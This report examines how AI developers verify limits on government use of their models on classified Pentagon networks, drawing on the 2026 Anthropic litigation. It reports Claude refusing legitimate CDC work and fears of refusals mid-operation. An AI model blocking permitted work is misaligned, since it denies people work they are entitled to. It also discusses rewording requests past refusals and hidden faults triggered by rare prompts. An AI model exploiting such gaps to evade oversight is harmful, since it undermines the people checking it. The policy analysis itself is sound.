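# Verifying limits on government use of AI in classified settings

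## Usage restrictions, classified networks and what a check requires

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), sell them to governments and the public with conditions attached. A usage restriction is a term in a contract or usage policy that forbids a customer to use a model for a stated purpose. The restrictions behind the recent disputes mostly concern mass surveillance of a country's own population and weapons that pick and attack targets without a human decision. Militaries and intelligence agencies do much of their most sensitive work on classified networks, which are computer networks for secret information that only people with a security clearance and a need to know can use. When a model runs on a classified network, its developer usually cannot see how it is used, and outsiders can see even less than the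 developer.

Verification means obtaining evidence good enough to tell whether a government customer has kept a restriction. Enforcement means preventing a breach, or imposing a consequence after one. Either can easily happen without the other. A filter that silently blocks a forbidden request enforces the restriction without telling anyone what the customer was doing. An auditor who uncovers a breach two years later has verified that it happened, but too late to prevent it.

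### Where restrictions stand and how developers enforce them

Most restrictions first appear in a public usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who buy through a cloud provider and people using another company's software that includes Claude. A contract makes the policy legally binding. For instance, Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers buying Claude through Google's Vertex cloud service incorporated the policy by reference and required those customers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their own users complied with it.

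Governments often get different terms from other customers. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a public body's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the example of allowing selected agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis while keeping its bans on domestic surveillance and on designing or using weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them, and an approval covers only the partner, use and conditions it names. A contract can also set a limit by referring to existing law. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) includes a clause that bars the model from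 independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. The public policy is therefore a poor guide to what a given agency has promised, since the relevant terms may be in a contract that few outsiders have read.

A developer has many ways to monitor and restrict the use of a model that runs on its own servers. Every request is tied to an account with a history. Classifiers, programs that label a request or an answer as permitted or suspect, screen the traffic. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists blocklists, reasoning models, reports from other users, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. When the software flags an account or conversation, trained staff assess it in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. The company can then warn the user,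 limit the account or close it. Anthropic can do the same and can also suspend a whole organisation, though members may ask for a review, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. Engineers call the filters, classifiers and monitoring software that run around a model its safety stack. The model is also trained to refuse certain requests, which works without anyone monitoring it.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in that time, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. Although Anthropic could examine the accounts itself, it learned which bans to reverse because the users could appeal and explain themselves.

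A developer sees less of how its model is used when another company provides access to it. Even on Vertex, an ordinary commercial cloud, the 2024 terms gave Anthropic data about how much a customer used Claude, but the data excluded the customer's content.

### What a classified network changes

The US government classifies secrets at three main levels, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. A clearance is the government's decision that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. To see particular information, the person must also need it for their job, a separate requirement called need to know. A developer's cleared staff (employees who hold a clearance and must not disclose what they see) therefore have no general right to browse what a customer does, however high their clearance.

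For cloud computing, the Pentagon uses a second scale, the Impact Levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency's security requirements guide for the department's cloud suppliers, *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), bases the levels on how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss or corruption could do. Level 2 holds public and other low-risk material, Level 4 holds controlled but unclassified information, and Level 5 is the lowest that may hold data from national security systems. Level 6 holds classified information up to secret.

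Level 7 is harder to define from public documents. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) doesn't cover missions above secret, and the agency's guide for providers refers customers to the intelligence community for cloud services at those levels. News reports describe Level 7 differently. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* puts top secret information at Level 7, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* mentions only "highly restricted data", and DW says Levels 6 and 7 go no higher than secret. DefenseScoop's account fits DISA's guides best, since Level 6 already includes secret information. Level 7 here therefore means anything above secret.

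Microsoft's secret-level cloud connects directly to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information, and cleared US citizens operate it, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Impact Level 6 rules also require physical separation from customers outside the federal government. Some classified systems are air-gapped, meaning physically separated from the internet, so no data reaches the developer unless someone carries it out. But people use the term loosely. TechTarget distinguishes total physical isolation from systems that may share a rack with others, and from "logical" gaps, so calling a system air-gapped doesn't establish whether any information flows back to a supplier.

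A classifier can run inside such a network if the customer lets someone install it, but its flags then go to people inside the network, under the customer's secrecy rules. The developer cannot look up the account, call the user or switch off access remotely unless the arrangement gives it a way. OpenAI accepts in its 2026 principles for national security partnerships that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. Anthropic has described under oath how much it can see inside Pentagon systems.

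Several companies may also be involved in supplying a system. DISA's guide gives the example of provider A's software running on provider B's infrastructure in provider C's data centre. For an AI model, there is often an integrator too, a company such as Palantir that builds a developer's model into the system the government uses. DefenseScoop reports that Claude reached the Pentagon's classified work through Palantir. DISA holds the prime contractor responsible for security down the whole chain and requires it to write its security obligations into every subcontract. Those rules protect the government's data from its suppliers, but a developer that wants its usage restrictions passed on through the integrator to the agency has to negotiate for that. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warns in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the relevant rights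 may be spread across several contracts, so the developer's own agreement with the government may not fully determine what happens in the field.

### The Pentagon's agreements, 2025–2026

Three dates frame the American cases.

- 14 July 2025: CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, announces contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.
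- 27 February 2026: the Pentagon breaks with Anthropic. The company has refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to label it a supply chain risk, which lets the government keep contractors from using its products, and President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using them.
- 1 May 2026: the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that will put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

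The break arose from the "all lawful uses" standard, which the Pentagon has sought since 2025 and under which the law, rather than the vendor's policy, sets the limits. In February 2026 the department was pressing developers to offer their models at every classification level under that standard, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which draws on Reuters.

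By September the department had largely replaced Claude. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the transition was about 90% complete and that he expected it to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, the Palantir system that had included Claude, had already moved, and Michael said they were using ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In the continuing litigation, Anthropic defeated one supply chain risk designation in California in August and lost its challenge to a second in Washington in September (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). On 18 November the government urged the Washington court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

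### One request, several answers

Suppose an analyst gives a model a table of device numbers, latitudes, longitudes and times, and asks it to summarise where each device goes and which devices travel together. Does that breach a restriction on surveillance?

The devices may be phones that an army unit issued to its own drivers, who agreed to the tracking, and the analyst may be planning supply routes. Anthropic's policy can allow tracking that people have agreed to. The devices may instead belong to suspected arms smugglers abroad, with data intercepted by an intelligence agency. The ordinary policy forbids this, because its ban on tracking people without their consent covers "analysis of previously collected data", but a foreign intelligence exception might allow it if the agency has one. Or the phones may belong to residents of an American city, and the analyst wants to use records the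 agency bought from a data broker to find out who went to a demonstration. That is domestic surveillance, which Anthropic's exception does not cover.

An emergency planner might use the same summary of the city's records to work out how many people an evacuation route must carry. Anthropic exempts aggregated analysis only if nobody then uses it for a forbidden purpose, so whether the analysis is allowed can depend on what happens after the model replies.

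How the agency got the records can also determine whether a use is allowed. OpenAI's principles define mass domestic surveillance partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", but a table of records looks the same whether or not a judge approved its collection. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the demonstration case depends on whether any law stops the agency from buying and searching such records, and the government's lawyers answer that question first.

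A model could infer from the coordinates that the phones are in Ohio. It could not tell whether a phone there belonged to an American or a foreign agent, or whether a phone in Turkey belonged to a travelling American. A classifier that flagged every location table would raise too many false alarms at an agency whose permitted work is full of them, while one that let them all through would miss the demonstration. The model could ask the analyst what the summary is for, but it could not check the answer.

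### Five things a check needs

Checking whether an agency has complied with a restriction, and acting on the finding, requires a record of use, knowledge of the purpose of that use, a clear standard, a person free to report, and a remedy.

The record has to show who made each request, when they made it, what they asked for and what the model returned, and it has to reach the checker complete and unaltered. A commercial developer collects much of this information by running the service. On a classified network, the log, if one exists, normally belongs to the agency or the integrator. A partial log can expose a breach but can't establish that none occurred.

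Most evidence of what an AI system is being used for is outside the system. In the location example, a checker would want the order that set the task, the legal authority for collecting the data, and some record of what the analyst did with the summary. Each may be in a different file with its own need-to-know rule, so even a perfect log of prompts would leave the hardest cases unresolved.

A clear standard lets two honest people look at the same facts and reach the same answer. "Mass" surveillance has no agreed threshold. Tillipman points to another vague word in OpenAI's amended Pentagon agreement, which bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. If information about particular Americans turns up as a by-product of a broader task, the parties can argue over whether the bar applies. Tillipman adds that when a contract defines its limits by reference to law, the government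 is often the only interpreter at the moment of use. Outsiders also need to see the contract text. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that The Intercept, a news site, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get documents on the July 2025 contracts, and that many of the more than 400 pages were heavily redacted.

Anyone who sees a breach must also be able to report it to someone with the power to act. Cleared staff may see a breach but have no lawful way to tell their own employer's management, let alone the public. OpenAI's principles rely instead on government oversight officials with "appropriate authority, expertise, and access", supported by audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants it. That could work if those officials are independent of the agency they oversee. Fear of commercial harm also discourages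 suppliers from speaking up, because after February 2026 any supplier thinking of accusing the Pentagon of a breach has Anthropic's experience to consider.

Remedies are part of enforcement more than verification, but without one the customer has little reason to care what a checker finds. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can close an account the same day. Under a traditional federal contract, Tillipman explains, a supplier in dispute with the government typically has to keep performing and seek relief later, usually in money. Anthropic's July 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, which is more flexible but gives the supplier only the remedies it negotiated. Termination comes after the conduct it is meant to punish, and it also ends every permitted use of the model. The developer may not even be able to terminate. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that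 the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until a replacement was ready if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

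## Claude on Pentagon networks and what Anthropic could see

Claude was used on classified networks before any rival model. Anthropic made it available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform that could hold information classified up to secret, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. By February 2026, national security agencies were using it for work including intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

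Most public information about how much of that work Anthropic could see comes from its lawsuits over the supply chain designation. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked both sides how Claude operates once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic answered in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April. The brief is unsworn legal argument, but its technical passages quote declarations that witnesses signed under penalty of perjury. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave a matching account in a parallel case in California. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on that account in her August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

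### From training to deployment

Anthropic trains a separate line of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers. Ordinary Claude's guardrails may cause it to refuse to work with classified material, so the company trained the government versions to handle such material better. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or to a prime contractor, and staff use it on a partner's platform.

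Those partners agreed to a usage policy with an addendum for government work. By January 2026 the policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic said it banned autonomous warfare because Claude was too unreliable for decisions where an error could kill soldiers or civilians, and mass surveillance because current law did not account for what AI can do with enormous amounts of information about Americans.

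Before anyone uses a new model in operations, the department and outside cloud providers test it by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. It only responds to the department's feedback and requests. Anthropic may get some hints from the feedback about what the department wants a model for. But because the tests come before operational use, Anthropic could not learn even from a full list of test prompts which tasks the department later used the model for.

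After approval, the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it answers, stay fixed. Anthropic cannot send a patch as it might for ordinary software. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which then has to be tested too. Anthropic says that its employees cannot log into a Pentagon system, that it has "no back door or remote kill switch", that it cannot view the department's prompts, and that it "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems".

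Claude Gov does have a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score and records it, as Lin notes in her order. The government's own systems therefore hold at least a crude record of suspicious requests, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard can't block a request or alter an answer. A score alone would show only that software rated a prompt as risky. It would help a checker if someone inside the government kept it with the prompt and was willing to hand over both.

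Anthropic qualified its claims in two important ways. It said it lacked access "under existing arrangements", so a different contract could give a developer more. It also denied having "direct" visibility, but it may learn things indirectly, such as when a partner reports a fault or an official passes on a complaint. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, which it got after 18 months of vetting, and personnel clearances. If its cleared engineers work on a deployed model, the department grants them access, decides what they do and oversees them. These engineers might learn a good deal about a particular use, but they would have to keep it secret.

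### Emil Michael's account

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, described the company as having much more control. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March 2026, the only analysis behind the designation, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. Anthropic's brief quotes a later declaration to the D.C. Circuit in which he went further, listing ways the company could affect a model before delivery and ways it "can continue to affect the functioning of its models" afterwards.

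The two sides agree about most of what happens before delivery. Anthropic builds the model, and its own witness accepted that the company can influence how Claude operates for the Pentagon until deployment. They disagree about whether the department would notice an undisclosed change. Parloff's (2026) live notes on a July hearing before Judge Lin, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, record the argument of James Harlow, a government lawyer, that nothing prevents Anthropic from adopting a new policy position and training it into the next model without telling anyone, and that every update gives it another chance. Harlow added that a model, unlike a rifle, can't be taken apart to see whether it meets the specification.

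Anthropic replied that the government tests every model, and that every advanced model is opaque, whoever makes it. Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted fault. That was enough to decide a lawsuit, but it doesn't establish that the tests would catch one. No finite set of prompts can rule out a behaviour that only a rare prompt triggers, so testing lowers the risk Michael described without removing it. The same limit applies to a developer testing whether its model's refusals will hold up in deployment.

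Anthropic and Michael gave conflicting sworn accounts of what happens after delivery. Anthropic said it has no means of reaching a deployed model, while Michael said the company can still affect one. They may disagree partly because they counted different things as ways to affect a model. Michael's declaration mentions cleared Anthropic engineers, and a replacement model also arrives "after delivery" of the previous one. By Anthropic's account, the department controls both routes because it decides who gets access and which new model to install.

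By the summer, the government had stopped claiming in California that Anthropic could disrupt a model in mid-operation. It dropped the claim in Washington too, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes. It focused instead on training and future updates.

Both accounts came from parties to a lawsuit, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to look powerless, because the less it could do to a deployed model, the weaker the case for calling it a threat. But the Pentagon had every reason to prove the opposite, and because it runs the networks, its engineers were best placed to find any connection back to Anthropic. Michael had told the court about an audit for "malicious or unintended software intrusions" in Anthropic's technology, and the government never claimed that the audit had found any. That silence is better evidence for Anthropic's account than either side's declaration. Still, Lin decided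 the case on the papers, and a claim can go undisputed in a lawsuit without being true.

In a declaration of 24 March, Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to phone them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Anthropic denied ever asking for such a role and offered contract language to disclaim it. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

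Whoever is right about the meeting, the developer would have learned something about secret use from an exception procedure of that kind, because the customer would have had to describe what it wanted to do. That knowledge would have been narrow, since the department would have called only about uses it had itself classed as forbidden, and the hard cases are those the two sides would class differently. A military would also, understandably, not want to call a supplier during an operation.

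### Why training is the only lever left

Lin's order lists three layers of protection in commercial Claude: training, real-time monitoring and the usage policy. On a Pentagon network, the monitoring can only record scores that Anthropic never sees. The usage policy is still binding, but Ramasamy called it a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The remaining protection is whatever Anthropic trained into the model before handing it over.

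A developer trains a model to refuse roughly by showing it many requests and rewarding it for declining some of them. Training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to decline similar requests, including ones it has not seen before. The weights then go onto the classified network, where the model declines forbidden requests without a connection to the developer or anyone watching. The refusal also stays in place because nobody at Anthropic can turn it off remotely.

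However, if Claude turns down a hundred requests to track American protesters and then agrees to the next one because the user worded it differently, Anthropic does not find out about any of these requests or how Claude responded.

Whether Claude refuses also depends on the text it receives: the user's request, any attached documents, the integrator's instructions, and the results from any tools it can use. A permitted task and a forbidden one can produce identical requests, as with the table of phone locations, and a user who expects a refusal can leave out the purpose.

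Anthropic's two red lines are especially hard to train into a model because both depend on facts outside any one conversation. Whether surveillance is "mass" surveillance depends on how many people an agency is watching, and a model answering one query about one person can't count the other queries. The model also can't see what happens after it answers, which determines whether a weapon is fully autonomous. A person may study the proposed target for an hour, or software may pass it straight to a missile. Claude might notice such a system if an integrator's instructions described it openly, but otherwise it would have little evidence of one.

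Dividing the work among agents makes this worse. Scientific American points out that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can coordinate teams of agents that split a complex task and work on the parts in parallel. If one agent sorts photographs, another matches names and a third draws up a list, each job may look innocent. The magazine asks whether anyone at Anthropic could tell where analysis ended and targeting began. It quotes Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University on the "whole armies of lawyers" trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans", and trainers can't teach a model a clearer definition than they have themselves.

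### When a refusal blocks permitted work

A model that reacts to wording will sometimes refuse legitimate requests. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, where the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with its partners and the government until the model suited the agency's mission.

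The government cited this episode repeatedly in court. At the July hearing, Harlow called it an example of a guardrail stopping a permitted use, which was exactly what the Pentagon feared would happen when lives were at stake. Anthropic answered that the CDC had been using the wrong product, since Claude Gov has different guardrails. Both points seem fair, because the episode proves that Claude has refused legitimate government work but is little evidence of how often Claude Gov would.

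It also shows that a developer finds out about a bad refusal when an annoyed customer gets in touch. An agency that receives help the contract prohibits has no reason to complain, and the developer can't discover that mistake itself on a classified network. Almost all the feedback Anthropic gets will therefore push it towards training a model that refuses less.

Michael expressed the fear more dramatically, telling Stone of Reuters that if an operator broke the terms of service, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation". In Stone's March 2026 report, he described a "holy cow" moment when he read the terms for AI models already embedded in sensitive military commands. He said there were dozens of restrictions, including one on planning an operation that might lead to explosions. Michael did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only AI model on the department's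 classified systems when he conducted his review.

Michael's warning conflates a breach of contract with a refusal by the model. A breach cannot stop a static model, which has no information about the contract or whether anyone has broken it. But the model could refuse a particular request at a bad moment, since an operation may involve thousands of requests and testers will not have tried them all. The danger Michael described is real in the case of refusals, but there is little evidence of how large it was. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation, though by his own company's account he would not necessarily have known. The department, which would have known, praised Claude's performance.

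The D.C. Circuit's majority nonetheless accepted the worry when it upheld one of the designations in September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes its reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". This seems to conflict with Ramasamy's statement that Anthropic cannot enforce its policy by technical means, though the two can be reconciled. Training can make Claude refuse some requests that would break the policy, but it can't make Claude apply the policy as written, because so much of the policy concerns purpose and scale.

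Government testers try the model on the sort of work they intend to give it, so they are likely to discover any refusal that gets in their way, and they can then ask for a different model or decline to install this one. If an agency openly wanted to do something forbidden, training the model to refuse could make the developer's objection plain before deployment. Such training would do much less against an agency that tested the model on ordinary tasks and later tried the forbidden one in careful wording.

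### The raid in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Scientific American, the Wall Street Journal later reported that the forces had used Claude during the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has publicly described what Claude did, if anything. It could have summarised intercepted messages or filled in forms.

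The argument that followed was over whether Anthropic had questioned Claude's use in the raid. A senior administration official gave the first public account in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The official said an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had involved Claude, and had asked in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the department, and had not discussed it with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That exception leaves open the possibility that someone at Anthropic did talk to Palantir.

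The court papers make it fairly clear that someone at Anthropic questioned a particular use of Claude. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael referred to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company that supplies operational support software to the Pentagon. Lin accepted that an employee had "questioned" the use, but found nothing in the record to show what the question meant. The executive might have doubted that Claude could do the task, or might have objected on moral or legal grounds. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and it is undisputed that Amodei assured the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection.

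At the hearing, Lin asked what the question had been. According to Parloff, Harlow replied that the question was unsuitable for the public record but concerned whether the use was proper. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued that even if the government's version was correct, one executive had asked a third party a question and nobody had interfered with anything.

It is not certain which operation this was. Lin's order uses only the label "Operation Incident". Michael, speaking at a public event, called it one of the most successful operations in recent memory but named neither the operation nor the AI company. The link to the Maduro raid comes from the official who spoke to Axios. The accounts also differ on timing. In the Axios account, the executive asked afterwards whether the forces had used Claude, while Harlow described an operation still under way. A question asked during an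 operation would be more serious for the military than one asked afterwards.

The Pentagon reacted strongly in either case. Axios reported in February that the Pentagon was considering cutting off Anthropic altogether, and the official said it would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this". Michael's memorandum listed the questioning among the reasons Anthropic had become a greater risk, and said the terms of service clearly permitted the use. Harlow told Lin that no company executive had any business questioning how and why the military was using the company's technology, and that the prime contractor had been concerned too.

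The military can reasonably argue that the tools used in a raid may be secret, and that an executive with no need to know should not expect a contractor to reveal them. But asking the integrator is about the simplest check a developer has when it cannot see how its model is being used. Palantir ran the platform, and Anthropic's usage policy bound its platform partners. If the official's account is right, an executive tried this check once, and the Pentagon treated it as a sign of disloyalty.

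Nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic learned about Claude's part in the raid through a formal channel. The public learned of it from a newspaper, which relied on people willing to talk about a classified operation. Such reporting can reveal a use that everyone had kept quiet, but it can't serve as a routine check because it covers only what sources choose to leak and rarely includes the prompts, the orders or the names of those who gave them.

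### The strikes on Iran

The United States began military operations against Iran on 28 February 2026, a day after President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. His order gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and the military kept using it in the meantime. In *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, Manson and Chang report for Bloomberg that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, was using Claude and other AI tools inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. The tools helped generate what the military calls points of interest, helped staff make decisions and sped up the work. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April.

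On that first day a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Manson and Chang report an estimated 120 children killed. The Bulgarian news report *AI във войната* (2026) puts the total at 150 civilians, including 120 children. It also summarises evidence gathered by The New York Times from satellite images, social media and verified videos, pointing to a precision strike at the same time as an attack on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. The school building had once belonged to the military compound, so one explanation is that US planners relied on old intelligence that nobody had rechecked. President Trump blamed Iran.

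In June, an interviewer for Bloomberg's programme The Circuit asked Amodei whether Claude had anything to do with the strike. His answer is the primary source for Anthropic's position. He said that Anthropic had no access and that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played.

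This is consistent with what his company had sworn in court two months earlier, when being unable to see how Claude was used helped its case. He had less to gain from saying so in an interview about the deaths of children, where a chief executive would surely have preferred to say that he had checked and that Claude was not involved.

In the same interview, however, Amodei said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. The company had established the principle that a human makes the final decision, and he thought the military had obeyed it. He could not have observed this and was presumably reasoning from how the military says it operates. He may well be right, but someone who does not know how a model was used cannot confirm that the use stayed within the rules, so his statement is best read as trust in the customer.

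Even full information might not settle the matter, because the restriction permits a good deal. Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that if AI identifies targets and people then decide which to bomb, the operation has the level of human supervision that campaigners want to require. But he worried about relying on AI to choose the candidate targets and about how much vetting they would get. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of military AI, warned in the Bloomberg report that human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

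A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision, because many officers work at once and planners may have chosen a target weeks before the strike. To find out whether people exercised real judgement in the case of the school, an investigator would need to know when the building went onto a target list, what put it there, what Maven showed the people who approved it, and how long they looked. If outdated intelligence was to blame, Claude might have repeated the old error, missed a newer photograph that contradicted it, or never processed the file at all.

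The Pentagon holds those records, and in June it was also conducting the official inquiry. NDTV Profit's *'Human Takes Final Call'* said then that the investigation had reportedly reached its final stages and that the US military had not accepted responsibility. Such an inquiry aims to explain why a missile hit a school, and it could do so without examining whether the use of Claude complied with a supplier's contract. Anthropic would learn what the inquiry found about Claude only if the Pentagon published the findings or passed them on.

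## Court rulings on vendor limits and secret contracts

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic led two federal courts to rule, four weeks apart, on whether the government may treat a supplier as a security risk for insisting on usage restrictions. The first court ruled against the Pentagon and the second for it. Neither had to decide what happens when a government secretly breaks a restriction, because Anthropic did not allege that the Pentagon had done so. The closest precedents on that question are a case about a Civil War spy and another about a stealth aircraft that the Navy never received.

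### Two designations under two statutes

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal decisions followed on 3 March under two separate laws.

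The older law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that global supply chains had left military networks open to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding forces. The power applies only where there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The secretary must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress.

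Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It also requires a written finding that no less intrusive measure would work, but it covers the acts of "any person". Its list of dangers adds extracting data and ends with "or otherwise manipulate". An agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it acts. It can postpone both if there is an urgent national security interest, and Hegseth determined that there was. A supplier can challenge a section 4713 decision only in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in Washington and one in California.

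### Judge Lin's rulings in California

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the challenges to the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders. On 26 March she suspended all three while the case continued. The court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* opens with the question of whether the company that made an AI tool or the department that uses it decides what the tool is safe to do. Lin didn't need to answer that question because her injunction left the Pentagon free to buy from another company. She found that the designation probably exceeded the statute. She also doubted the Pentagon's security concerns because it had worked with Anthropic under the same terms for over a year, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* notes.

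On 27 August Lin issued a final ruling on the written record, without a trial. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memorandum had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level rose. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

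The Pentagon's other actions also didn't fit its stated fear. On 24 February, Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

Lin also held that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct. She read the section as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a technology supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". This also matters for verification, because asking questions is one of the few checks available to a developer.

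The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote the assessment of Anthropic instead, while he was negotiating with the company. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin repeated that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

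### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the Washington case, a panel of three judges refused on 8 April to suspend Anthropic's section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military gets vital AI during a war.

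On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. His argument depends on the word "manipulate", which he took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions because it trains Claude to decline some tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling this a "certainty" rather than a risk.

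Anthropic had argued that the statute required malice. Katsas saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that they were irrelevant because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about the other statute, since that law refers to an "adversary" and the one before him to "any person".

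Katsas then found "ample support" for the Pentagon's worry. Restrictions in Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". He also gave weight to how Anthropic trains Claude. Besides blocking specific tasks such as making biological weapons, the company trains the model on a "constitution", a document of broad principles meant to give it a stable character and values. A customer can test for a blocked task fairly easily, but predicting how a model will apply a principle like respect for political freedom in an untested situation is much harder. This seems to me the best support for the majority's worry.

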